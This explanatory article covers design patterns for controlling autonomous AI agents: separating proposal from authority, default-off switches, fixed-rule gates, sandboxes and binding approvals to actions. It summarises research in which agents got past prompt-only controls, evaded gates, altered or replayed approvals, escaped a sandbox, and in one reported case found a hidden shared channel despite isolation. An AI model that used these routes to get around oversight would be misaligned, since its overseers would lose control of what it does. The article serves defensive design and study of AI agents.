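# Separating proposal from authority, and shipping autonomous agent subsystems switched off

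## What do the two patterns mean, and how do they work in one system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing each step, such as reading a file, running a command or calling another service, based on the results so far. Many agents work only when a person gives them a task, but some also contain subsystems that start work unprompted. An agent subsystem is a part of an agent with its own trigger and task, such as a loop that runs every hour, looks for recent failures and drafts repairs. Other subsystems rewrite the agent's instructions or change its source code.

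An autonomous agent subsystem can act when nobody has asked it to and nobody is watching. Developers limit it with two design patterns, often used together. When proposal is separated from authority, the subsystem can describe a change but has no means of applying it. Under the default-off pattern, the subsystem ships with its main switch off and does nothing until its operator turns it on. The operator is the person or team that runs the system and is responsible for its configuration.

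### The parts and their names

A proposal is a recorded description of a change, such as a database entry, a draft specification or a finished patch. It has no effect on the running system until something else applies it.

Authority is the enforced ability to make a change take effect. A developer can instruct a model to "ask before you edit anything", and the model may comply nearly every time, but the instruction does not remove the program's ability to edit. If the program has no write access to the files, the limit holds whatever text the model produces. In an authority asymmetry, enforced limits prevent the proposing part from applying its own proposals or widening its own permissions, while some other party can do both.

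A gate and an executor stand between a proposal and its effect. The gate is a check outside the model that allows a proposal, refuses it or sends it to a person. *Ouroboros + Venom (O+V)* (Russell, 2026) describes a gate in JARVIS, Russell's project for an assistant that modifies its own code. This gate consists of fixed rules applied to file paths, command strings and the parsed structure of code. The model's arguments are not an input to the rules, so they block a command to erase the disk even if the model argues persuasively that it is safe. The executor holds the credentials and carries out approved changes. One program can be both gate and executor, provided that the proposing part cannot rewrite or bypass it.

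A master flag is the top-level setting that, when off, disables a whole subsystem regardless of its other settings. It usually has narrower permissions below it, each for one type of action. A default-off feature stays disabled unless an operator has explicitly enabled it. A kill switch stops something already running, and usually belongs to a feature that is on by default.

### The combined rule

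When a system uses both patterns, a change that a subsystem wants to make has to meet four conditions:

`takes effect = master flag on AND specific permission on AND gate passes AND any required approval exists`

Because the conditions are joined by AND, meeting one cannot make up for failing another. A change with excellent test results is still blocked if a permission is off, and a person's approval cannot override the gate's refusal. When the policy requires approval, all four conditions must be true, so only one of the sixteen possible combinations lets the change through. When it doesn't, only the other three conditions apply, and one of eight combinations lets the change through.

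Unlike the other conditions, the master flag controls whether the subsystem runs at all. When it is off, there are no proposals for the gate to check. When it is on but the specific permission is off, proposals accumulate without taking effect, and the operator can read them before deciding whether to turn that permission on.

Sometimes a condition has no value because a policy file is missing or a reviewer never replies. A system that fails closed treats the missing value as a "no". Russell's paper records a move toward failing closed in JARVIS. In the April 2026 version, JARVIS displayed a medium-risk change for five seconds and then applied it unless the operator typed a cancel command. An addition from May describes a preview branch that the operator can inspect for up to 300 seconds, after which the default is to reject the change, so a lack of response no longer counts as consent.

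### One failure, from detection to merge

The agent-utilities Python library for running groups of agents uses both patterns. knuckles-team's *Enabling Autonomous Evolution* is the project's guide to the loops that let the system improve itself. It can illustrate how the parts fit together, but it is not evidence that the design works, because it is a small project's description of itself and contains no count of proposals made, bad changes stopped or good changes delayed.

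Suppose one of the agents crashes whenever an outside service returns an empty reply. (The crash and the quality score below are invented, but the steps and settings come from the guide.) As shipped, the library does nothing about the crash. The scheduler contains a job that would look for such failures, but the job's setting, `KG_FAILURE_EVOLUTION`, is false.

Once the operator changes the setting to true, the loop reads the past day's failures every hour from Langfuse, a service that logs the activity of language-model programs. It finds the crashes and writes a topic about them into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. The system then drafts a remedy from the topic. At this stage it can write only topics, draft specifications and proposed descriptions of agents or teams. None of the proposed code runs, and nothing changes status.

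Validation comes next. A candidate has to clear four rules:

- its quality scores must reach the set thresholds;
- its record must have the form that the project's governance rules prescribe;
- the regression check must have recorded a pass;
- no active prohibition in the knowledge graph may apply to it.

A regression check tests whether a change breaks something that worked or brings back an old fault. In agent-utilities, the check for a remedy is tied to the failures the remedy addresses, in this case the empty replies. The system saves every verdict. A recorded "hold" blocks the proposal until a later run records a pass, so retrying the promotion does not clear the hold.

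Suppose the remedy passes every check and receives a quality score of 0.91, above the documented threshold (`KG_GOLDEN_MERGE_THRESHOLD`) of 0.85. The proposal is still not promoted automatically, because a separate setting, `KG_GOLDEN_AUTO_MERGE`, is false. The combined rule requires all its conditions to be true, and here the master flag is on and the gate has passed, but the specific permission is off. A higher score would not change the result, because the threshold only determines which proposals are eligible for automatic promotion, and the operator chooses whether to allow it. Until the operator allows it, a person has to promote the proposal by changing its status in the knowledge graph from proposed to active.

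A promoted proposal does not change the code until it is published. The library's action policy assigns each kind of action a level of freedom, and the default level for publishing a promoted change is "approval required". A person must grant the approval, and then either a person or another agent can trigger the publication, which uses up the approval.

The software then assembles the change. If the proposal contains code files, a sandbox (an isolated place for running code) checks that each file compiles and tries to import it. A file that fails never reaches a branch. If the proposal is in prose, the software turns it into a specification and a task list for a human programmer. In a later addition to the design, a language model can write the code itself, but only for one existing Python file named in the proposal. The publisher makes a fresh working copy of the repository, runs the proposal's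 tests and the regression check there, and commits the result to a local branch, which is a separate line of the code's history that leaves the main version unchanged.

After publication, the software also runs a standing set of probes that score the branch on several capabilities, and it compares the scores with a stored baseline. If any score has dropped, the software deletes the branch. knuckles-team openly states that a working copy with no probes goes unmeasured, so this test never blocks it and the change continues to the human reviewer. By contrast, an error in the policy engine, elsewhere in the same chain, stops the promotion.

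That reviewer reads the branch and takes it through the normal release process. The standard publisher never pushes code to a shared repository or merges it into the main version. A team can replace it with its own publisher, which may push branches and open requests for review. The guarantee then depends on that team's code.

knuckles-team describes the separation between the parts as policy checks and modules inside one library, and mentions no separate credentials for publishing. Under the strict meaning of authority, that is a weaker barrier than an account without write access.

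### What auto-merge hands over

`KG_GOLDEN_AUTO_MERGE` delegates the promotion step, which is the change of status inside the knowledge graph. Despite its name, the setting does not merge code automatically.

With the setting on, the 0.91 proposal no longer waits for a person to promote it. The library first checks the action policy, and it blocks the promotion if the action is forbidden or exceeds the rate limit, or if the policy engine fails. Under the shipped "approval required" level, the library still changes the status to active, and it queues a request for approval to publish the branch. The code does not change until a person approves that request.

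The combined rule applies separately to each of the two effects. The internal status changes because the flag, the permission and the gate are all satisfied and the policy requires no prior approval. The code does not change, because it requires an approval that does not exist. The statement "a human approves every change" is therefore true only of the code. Knuckles-team treats the status change as internal and the code change as the one that matters. That is reasonable if nothing else acts on an active record. An operator would want to confirm that nothing does, because some of the proposals describe agents and teams rather than code.

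The operator can loosen the arrangement further by setting the publication level to "auto". A promoted proposal then produces its branch at once, though the branch is still local and a person still merges it. The rule that sets this level is stored in the knowledge graph, where the loops also write their proposals. The arrangement therefore also depends on the loops being unable to write rules there, and the guide does not explain what stops them.

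### Why some switches start on

The main settings and their defaults are these:

| Setting | Default | What it enables |
|---|---|---|
| `KG_LOOP` | false | An hourly cycle that gathers material and drafts proposals |
| `KG_FAILURE_EVOLUTION` | false | Topics and remedies drawn from logged failures |
| `KG_ANOMALY_CONSUMER` | true | Topics drawn from performance anomalies |
| `KG_GOLDEN_AUTO_MERGE` | false | Automatic promotion of proposals that pass the gates |
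| `FLEET_RECONCILER` | false | Corrections that bring running agents back to their registered state |

Each loop in the table has its own flag, which the operator sets in the installation's configuration file. There is no master flag. The stated reason for the "false" entries is that "turning a fleet autonomous is a deployment decision", which the library should not make for the people who install it. The exception in the table gives some indication of which loops the developers thought this reasoning covered.

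The anomaly consumer turns existing records of unusual performance into topics for later attention. knuckles-team justifies setting it to "true" by default on the grounds that it is cheap, calls no language model, and only proposes. The last reason would not have been enough by itself, because `KG_LOOP` also only proposes and is off by default. The difference is probably that `KG_LOOP`'s hourly cycle uses a language model to write its drafts, which costs money on every run and produces text that somebody has to judge. If the anomaly consumer goes wrong, the operator gets a list of useless topics.

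It is also an example of separation without default-off, because the component runs from the first day and has no authority over anything. A system can also have default-off without separation. For example, a subsystem that cleans up old log files could ship switched off but, once on, delete files with its own credentials and no further check. Its operator decides once, when turning it on, and is not asked again. Russell's JARVIS lies between the two. Many of its new features arrive switched off, but the pipeline they join writes low-risk changes to disk after automatic checks, and the setting that lets it commit them is on by default. That design has a gate outside the model but no second party for low-risk changes.

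Other developers set different defaults for different types of action. In Happier, a product in which agents work in sessions, an agent may by default create a session, send messages to one, and read the status and history of those it is permitted to see, according to the product's *Agent autonomy* documentation. Stopping or archiving another session requires the operator's explicit permission. Happier's default allows more than proposing, since creating a session has consequences, but it withholds actions the developers class as destructive and controls over accounting and user approval.

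### Where the vocabulary comes from

Neither "authority asymmetry" nor "master flag" is a standard term. Knuckles-team writes "propose-only" and "off by default" for much the same ideas.

Russell often uses the term "master flag." His template for adding new capabilities begins with a master flag that defaults to false, and he applies it, for instance, to a component that searches a tree of possible repairs when a test fails. But he calls the same setting a "master kill" when he explains how to turn the component off again, and he uses "master switch" both for settings that default to true and for some that default to false. Readers of such documentation have to look up each default because they can't tell it from the name.

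Russell's term for limits on authority is "authority invariant", which covers less than authority asymmetry. JARVIS has components that record past failures and predict which changes are risky. Their output is advisory. It can raise a change's risk level, so that a person sees a change that would otherwise have gone through unseen, but it cannot lower the level or override a fixed rule. This restriction does not prevent the pipeline that writes a change from also applying it, and JARVIS allows that for low-risk changes. Engineers who don't know either term discuss the same designs as feature flags, approval gates and separation of duties.

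## Why should the part that proposes an action not also apply it?

The argument for separating proposal from authority has four premises:

- Some proposals are wrong, and some come from an agent that an outsider has manipulated.
- Telling an agent to ask first does not hold it back when it fails to ask.
- A check by something other than the proposer catches some of the bad proposals.
- The check is reliable only if the proposer cannot alter it.

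When one part of a system both drafts changes and applies them, every mistake it makes takes effect. If the premises hold, giving another part the power to apply changes stops some of those mistakes. Only measurement can show how many it stops and how much good work it also blocks.

### How well the premises hold

An agent can propose the wrong action by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. A repair loop, for example, can misread a log and draft a fix for a fault that does not exist. A language model is open to manipulation because it receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or an error message can redirect it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers can filter inputs, but Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, points out that filters do not help when every input was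 trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file.

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace a barrier. Three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) received the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model ruled on 150 proposed operations five times, which produced 2,164 usable decisions in total. Together, the models let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rules.

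Those figures need care because Jing's main scoring counts a request for confirmation as an execution. That suits an agent that runs unattended and answers its own requests, but it is harsh on a model that followed its prompt and whose request would have reached a person. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its decisions. The result is therefore weak evidence of disobedience and better evidence that an instruction achieves little when no mechanism holds the action back until someone replies. The models were also inconsistent. Even with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, five rulings on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

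An independent check catches errors but can also introduce them. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) studied a task in which one language model proposes one of seven options and a second model call reviews the proposal. The right answer was the best option that respected a protected constraint. Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever a program could parse the recommendation. Under an "evidence gate", the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer's record showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not, and a program verified that record against the task data.

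With each of the two small open models that Ali tried (Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B), broad override spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals. The gate spoiled none and corrected rule-breaking proposals just as often. As Ali acknowledges, the rule itself guarantees that the gate protects correct proposals, and the experiment measured how much they needed protecting. The contrast was smaller when the models wrote their own proposals. With Qwen, broad override corrected two errors and spoiled seven right answers, while the gate corrected one error and spoiled no right answers. With Mistral, broad override corrected six errors and spoiled four right answers, while the gate changed no outcomes.

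These are small models on artificial tasks, but they suggest that a checker's power needs limits as much as a proposer's. A gate that can only allow or refuse cannot replace a good action with a bad one, though it can still do harm by refusing a good one, such as an urgent repair.

The proposer must also be unable to change the check. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run many agents, has the agents propose actions and a separate policy engine decide on them. The rules are kept in a repository that the agents cannot write to, and two people must sign them. Jing likewise puts the gate, its rules and the log outside the agent's writable area.

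An agent can also change a verdict without write access, by sending the gate false context. A gate with fixed rules returns the same answer for the same input, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* warns that falsified context will reliably produce a false verdict. Suppose a rule forbids changes to network routing during a deployment. If the gate relies on the agent to report whether a deployment is running, the agent can get around the rule by reporting that none is. The gate therefore has to collect the facts itself, as Ali's program does when it compares the reviewer's record with the task data.

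### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so a single accident or successful deception is not enough to open the lock. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. The combined rule for agents has the same form because it also requires several conditions to be met.

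Two of their other principles also apply. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, so nothing can bypass the gate. Least privilege gives each program only the access its job needs, which limits the damage when a check fails.

David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duty from accounting into computer security in 1987. They argued that military security was mostly about secrecy, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. Their remedy was to divide each transaction among several people. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment, so a false payment requires some of them to conspire. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a procedure as sound should not be able to execute it.

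Access-control engineers also separate deciding from enforcing. In XACML, a standard language for access rules, a "policy decision point" decides whether to permit a request and a "policy enforcement point" applies that decision (Xi, 2026, *Persona—Execution Separation*). In an agent system, the agent makes the request, the gate corresponds to the decision point, and the executor corresponds to the enforcement point. Xi lists two recent systems, the Organizational Control Layer and Agentao, that separate a model's proposals from authorised execution in roughly this way.

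### An ordinary case: resizing Pods in Kubernetes

Infrastructure software separates the two jobs even where no language model is present. Kubernetes runs programs across groups of machines and reserves processor time and memory for each Pod, its basic unit of running software. An add-on, the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, adjusts those reservations to match actual use. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes its three components:

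- The recommender studies past and current use and records a target, a lower bound and an upper bound.
- The updater compares the recommendation with what running Pods have. If the gap is large enough and the policy permits, it resizes the Pods or evicts them so that replacements start.
- The admission controller applies the target to Pods as they are created.

In the mode called "Off", the recommender keeps working but nothing applies its figures automatically. An operator can read them and decide.

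Google's version for bare-metal clusters goes further by omitting, by default, the components that could act on a recommendation. According to Google Cloud's *Configure vertical Pod autoscaling*, it only makes recommendations unless the operator sets `enableUpdater` to true, which installs the updater and the admission controller. In the sample output, the recommender proposes 0.587 of a processor core for a container called "hamster", within a range of 0.1 to 1, and a person has to enter that figure in the configuration by hand.

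The separation is useful even though nobody suspects the recommender of malice, because calculating a figure disturbs nothing, while applying it may restart a running service. The comparison with agents is limited, however. A recommendation is a few numbers in fixed fields, each of which the operator can keep within a minimum and maximum. An agent with command-line access can propose almost anything, so a gate has to determine what the command would do.

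### Jing's test of a separated system

Jing built a system for that harder problem of governing an agent that can run commands and change files on a Windows computer. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate decides whether to clear each one, a privileged executor carries out only the cleared actions, and an independent auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate applies a file of 17 fixed rules and uses no language model. Actions reach it as command strings or as "structured intents", which are forms with a closed list of operations, full file paths and typed arguments. With a structured intent, the gate does not have to interpret command syntax.

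The gate returns one of three verdicts. ALLOW lets the action proceed. DENY blocks it unless someone explicitly overrides the verdict. ASK sends it to a person, and no reply counts as a refusal. The main results nevertheless count every ASK as executed, the same pessimistic assumption used in the prompt experiment.

The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations;
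- 122 attempts to get a dangerous operation past the rules;
- 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or to misuse an approval;
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file.

Jing fixed the cases before evaluating any version of the system and ran them against eight variants, from direct execution with no check to the configuration meant for deployment. Five of the 122 bypass attempts could not have run even without a gate, so the effective attack success rate uses the other 117. The table gives the five variants that allow a direct comparison. (The counts follow from Jing's percentages.)

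| Variant | Successful attacks, of 117 | Effective attack success | Normal tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate on command strings | 51 | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture plus a file check before execution | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another variant accepted only structured intents and let 22.2% of attacks through. Only 18 of the attacks could take the form of structured intents, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

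#### What the sandbox contributed

With the four roles in place and the gate working, 36 of 117 attacks still succeeded. The sandbox, which restricts where the agent's processes can write, stopped 27 of those 36. The file check did not change the number of successful attacks. These two steps, the last in the table, are the only ones that each add a single mechanism. The earlier variants differ in several ways, including the inputs they accept and how they handle errors, so the fall from 115 to 36 does not measure the value of any single part.

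This is evidence that putting a second component between the agent and the machine is not enough. The gate checks a description of an action, and the same action can be described in many ways, whereas the sandbox limits the action itself. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, Jing's system needed least privilege as well as separation of privilege. The result also matters for designs like knuckles-team's, which separate the two parts inside one library. If the proposing part keeps the operating system's permission to write to a file, any gap in the checks exposes that file.

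Even the sandboxed version leaked, at a rate of 7.7% (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 14.0%). Jing also reports a separate "false allow" rate, which fell from 100% under direct execution to 23.0% in the deployed configuration. Some of the remaining false allows may be ASK verdicts that a person would have rejected.

#### What it cost in normal work

The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals; the gate by itself refused no normal task. The first count was 11 of the 54 normal tasks (20.4%), but five of those were errors in Jing's model of the sandbox, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. Correcting them left six refusals (11.1%). Jing traces these to a temporary area where the gate permitted work but the sandbox did not, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. An operator could probably prevent some of these refusals by aligning the two boundaries.

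The other drawbacks were small or fixable. The gate uses no language-model tokens, whereas the prompt-only models cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision. The log was complete when one process wrote to it at a time, but it lost 31.32% of its entries with eight simultaneous writers. A file lock stopped the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Looking up a recent approval in a log of 50,000 lines took 163.83 milliseconds until Jing changed the search method, which cut the time to 0.83 milliseconds.

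#### Altered and reused approvals

An early version of the system tied each approval to the description of an action. An agent could get a file approved, change its contents and then have the executor run the new version. After Jing made the executor compare the file with the approved one just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of such alterations, up from 61.3%. In a live test with a decoy file, two of seven alterations deleted the decoy before the fix, and none ran after it. The overall attack figure stayed at 30.8%, because the 117 bypass attempts do not involve altered approvals.

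Approvals also remained valid after use. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to replay one, and 100% after approvals became single-use. Separating the planner from the executor had not prevented either problem, since both arise between a sound decision and its execution.

Jing found four faults by running the benchmark, all of which design review had missed: these two defects, the lost log entries, and a programming error. The system treated the error as a reason to refuse, so a broken feature looked like strict security. Systems that fail closed tend to hide faults this way, and an operator who counts only successful attacks will not notice them.

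#### How far the numbers reach

Jing works alone, wrote both the system and the benchmark, and ran everything on one Windows machine. After the benchmark exposed faults in the system, Jing fixed them and measured the system again on the same cases, which may make the later versions look better than they are.

The 7.7% comes partly from a model of the sandbox. Jing checked it by running 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox in a relocated copy of the deployment. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6%) had a real effect. The close match offers limited reassurance, because the model predicted 3.0% for those same 66 attacks, and across all 94 none of its five predicted successes matched the five that occurred. One of the five actual successes was an escape that deleted a file outside the permitted area without any warning. The evidence that the sandbox matters is stronger than the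 evidence for the exact rate. Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and then off, and switching it off let through 45 that it had refused, with no change in the other direction.

The comparison with prompts is even looser, because the three models were tested on a sample of 150 cases and the architecture on all 313. By majority vote over five runs, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 bypass attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Claude Opus 5 failed to execute one of 30 normal tasks, and the other two models executed all of them. By this measure, prompts obstruct less normal work than the gate and sandbox do. But a request for confirmation counts as an execution here too, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls on normal tasks. If a person had to answer those requests, the prompt would have been more disruptive than the gate and sandbox.

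### Would a better model need a gate?

If an agent made no mistakes, a gate would only get in its way. Models have improved quickly, and an operator may reasonably ask whether a wrongful refusal rate of one in nine is worth paying. The answer depends on a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the controls stop, and *f* the share of good proposals that they wrongly refuse. Let *L* be the loss from one harmful action and *V* the cost of one wrongful refusal. The controls pay for themselves, leaving aside the cost of running them, when

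`p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × V`

Jing's results supply rough values for two of these. The sandboxed system stopped 106 of the 115 attacks that succeeded under direct execution, so *c* is about 0.92, and *f* is about 0.11. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, the controls are worth having when a harmful action costs more than about 12 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If a better model reduces the harmful share to one in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 120 times. (The harmful shares are invented, and a rate measured on deliberate attacks may not hold for honest mistakes.)

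The objection is therefore reasonable for minor, reversible actions, but much weaker for deleting a customer database, where the loss can be many thousands of times greater than the harm from a delay. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly recommends this kind of separation for agents that move money or change critical records, but calls it often excessive for low-risk assistants.

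A model that performs better on average can still follow a planted instruction, and an operator who relies on its judgement has to test that judgement again whenever the supplier updates the model. A gate with fixed rules gives the same result for the same action, whichever model proposed it.

### Can a gate tell whether a permitted action is wise?

Separating proposal from authority mostly cannot stop a bad proposal that breaks no rule. The O'Reilly article gives the example of an insurance agent with authority to quote for properties worth up to £10 million. When it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the software blocks the proposal and sends it to a senior underwriter. But if the agent offered a foolishly low premium on a £9 million property, and no rule covered the premium, the proposal would go through. Jing's gate has the same limit, because it can enforce only constraints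 that someone has managed to list.

Ali measured the downside of this in a second set of tasks, where the models chose among portfolios of public projects and some proposals obeyed every rule without being the best choice. For these proposals, a reviewer with broad override often found the best portfolio, but the evidence gate blocked such improvements. The share of best choices was therefore lower with the gate than with broad override, by 51.0 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 points with Mistral. However, broad override also spoiled many portfolios that were already the best choice. Among proposals that broke no rule, the gate did better overall only if more than 46.2% were already the best choice with Qwen, or more than 68.3% with Mistral.

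The objection is right about the gate, but it does not justify giving the proposer authority to act. A gate limits the damage, but something else has to judge which actions within that limit are sensible. A person can do this as long as they have time to read the proposals. A second model can also do it by raising doubts, without being able to approve anything the rules forbid, as the advisory components of Russell's JARVIS do. Jing proposes a similar combination, in which a model handles questions of context and fixed rules make the final decision, but has not tested it.

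### What happens when agents approve one another?

Separation of duty between people works because nobody can sign off their own request and the colleague who signs has some reason to refuse a bad one. Jing quotes an analysis by the company Kovrr, which warns that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". When agent A proposes an action and agent B approves it, the log records two names, but B's approval adds little protection if A can give B instructions or write the summary B relies on.

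In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) cast a language model as a senior associate in an audit and asked it to estimate a balance. Another party then told it that the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Across twelve model settings from four model families, the agents moved their estimates under pressure from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer at another firm. In most settings they held firm only against the client's chief financial officer. The challengers were scripted human characters, so applying the result to agents that review each other is an inference. If it does apply, a reviewing agent may drop a sound objection because the proposing agent insists, even if the two are not colluding.

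A second reviewer adds less protection the more it defers to the first. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, 5.5% get past both. If it always adopts the first verdict, 10% get past, and the second review catches nothing more. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, even when neither has seen the other's verdict.

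Ali's results also show that a reviewing agent's behaviour depends heavily on the model. In one experiment, the reviewer could keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it to a person. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rules. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse choices. Neither model escalated any case.

Isolation between agents can also fail. Ali cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a shared channel and developed conventions for assigning work, putting it on hold and vetoing it.

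The remedy is to end every chain of approvals with a person or a gate with fixed rules, which the agents can neither instruct nor persuade. Agents can still review one another's proposals before that point, as a filter. Wang recommends that a reviewed judgement change only in response to new evidence and that the organisation decide deliberately who may challenge it. Both rules would make deference between agents easier to spot.

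How well this works in practice is unknown. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* claims that separate powers make collusion difficult, but this assumes that the policy engine receives honest inputs, and colluding agents would have every opportunity to falsify them. Jing excluded collusion between agents from the study, so the 7.7% applies to one agent facing a gate and a sandbox, not to a group of agents that share the work of approval.

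## How does an approval stay tied to the action it approved?

A person or a gate with fixed rules can reach the right verdict and still not control what happens, because seconds or days may pass before the agent acts on it. In that time the agent may alter the action, a file name may come to refer to a different file, the facts behind the approval may change, or the approver may withdraw it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks a condition and then relies on it after it has stopped being true.

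*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simple case in which an agent prepares to install software and the owner then revokes the only approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check for modifications passes. The service installs the software and reports success, although the installation is no longer approved.

Payment systems had to solve this problem before agents existed. Under European rules for remote payments, a payer's code is valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval given to an agent should likewise cover exactly the action that runs. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* for developers recommends a fresh credential for every transaction, because malware that captures a code valid for a whole session can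 use it to authorise any transaction.

### Seventeen approvals that did not hold

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 public security advisories for three agent products: 13 for OpenClaw, 2 for Cursor and 2 for Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the reported faults.

In 12 of the 17 faults, the approval did not cover what was actually done, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. One product displayed a command and ran a different program. Another fault turned permission for one exact command into permission to run the same program with other arguments. In a third, the user approved an action on one machine and it ran on another.

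In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts it relied on had changed. For instance, a user could approve a script, and the product would still run it after someone had rewritten it. One queued action ran even though the operator had tightened the policy while it waited.

Checking that an approval is still valid just before execution could help with the five but not with the 12, where the approval was valid but the action was the wrong one. The advisories are examples of these failures and don't show how often they occur, because most concern one product and Santos-Grueiro's selection rules excluded related faults such as forged approvals.

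Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval features of agent frameworks. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight frameworks. Three kept it intact, one kept it partly intact, and four let another party change the action after it was approved. The tests covered the features as documented, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

### The steps of a sound handover

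Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation, in which the system decides whether an action has authority at the moment the action takes effect. Suppose an agent wants to close support ticket 42, and approval 3 permits this for version 7 of the ticket. A sound handover has seven steps:

1. The agent submits a typed proposal, a form with fixed fields for the effect's identifier, its target (ticket 42), the operation (set the status) and the content ("closed").
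2. Trusted software computes a digest of the content, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The approval covers the identifier, target, operation and digest together, so it does not fit ticket 99 or a different status.
3. The approval service confirms that the grant is live, meaning that nobody has revoked or replaced approval 3.
4. The ticket service confirms the facts on which the approval depends, here that the ticket is still at version 7.
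5. The program that coordinates the work confirms that any earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled this branch of the task.
6. If the approval is good for one use, the system confirms that it is unspent.
7. The ticket service repeats the checks, spends the approval and changes the ticket in one atomic operation, so no other change can come between the check and the write.

The agent may carry the identifiers of its approvals, but it cannot issue or edit the evidence. The service responsible for each fact signs it. An earlier check can quickly reject requests that are bound to fail, but its result is provisional until the last step.

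The rule is that an effect may happen only if at least one complete justification supports it at the moment of the write. In simplified notation, for an effect *e* and a justification *J*:

```
allowed(e) = there is a J such that
    the grant in J is live and covers e
    AND the facts in J are current
    AND the dependencies in J are finished
    AND the binding in J matches e exactly
    AND the path in J is still open
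    AND every claim in J was issued for J
```

The "binding" is the match between the request and the approved effect, and the "path" is the branch of work through which the agent acts. A policy may leave out facts, dependencies or paths that do not apply, but it must always require a grant and a binding. An action needs only one complete justification, so if the owner revokes one approval while another still covers the same effect, the action can go ahead.

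### Why two true facts do not make one approval

The last line of the condition guards against an error that is easy to build in. Suppose approval 3 was for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone issues approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Does the version match the ticket? | Correct result |
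|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Live grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

A program that checks the two conditions separately will accept the mixture in the bottom row, because approval 3 is live and approval 4 matches version 8. But no live approval covers the current version of the ticket. Whoever gave approval 3 had seen an older version and might have refused the newer one.

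A single justification must meet every condition. If each condition could be met by a different justification, the checker could accept a set of claims that no single justification supports. To prevent this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification the claim belongs to, and the checker rejects any set of claims whose identifiers differ.

A component that gathers current facts from several services can produce this mixture by itself, without an attacker forging anything. However, Santos-Grueiro found the error only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories is an instance of it. In one constructed case, the checker refused a mixed approval but accepted it after Santos-Grueiro removed the comparison of identifiers.

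### What single use does and does not prevent

An agent can repeat an action if its approval stays valid after use, as Jing found before making approvals single-use. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in an assistant for electricity control rooms. When the model proposes a simulation or a forecast, the software holds the proposal and issues a token tied to that user, session, tool and set of arguments. The token expires, and all the server's processes share one record of its use, so two simultaneous attempts to use it cannot both succeed.

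Where software keeps that record matters. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an approval normally worked only once, but it worked again after a rollback to an earlier saved state because the rollback also reset the approval to "unused".

A single-use token does not stop an agent from requesting the same action again under a new identifier. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay and counts uses against the action itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents share a limit, a valid credential is not enough if another agent has already spent the full amount authorised for the task.

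*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, marks an approval for one exact call as used before the call goes out, and the approval stays used even if the tool fails. This prevents a duplicate when the tool did its work but the reply was lost, though it also means asking the approver again after a real failure.

### Do agents notice that an approval has lapsed?

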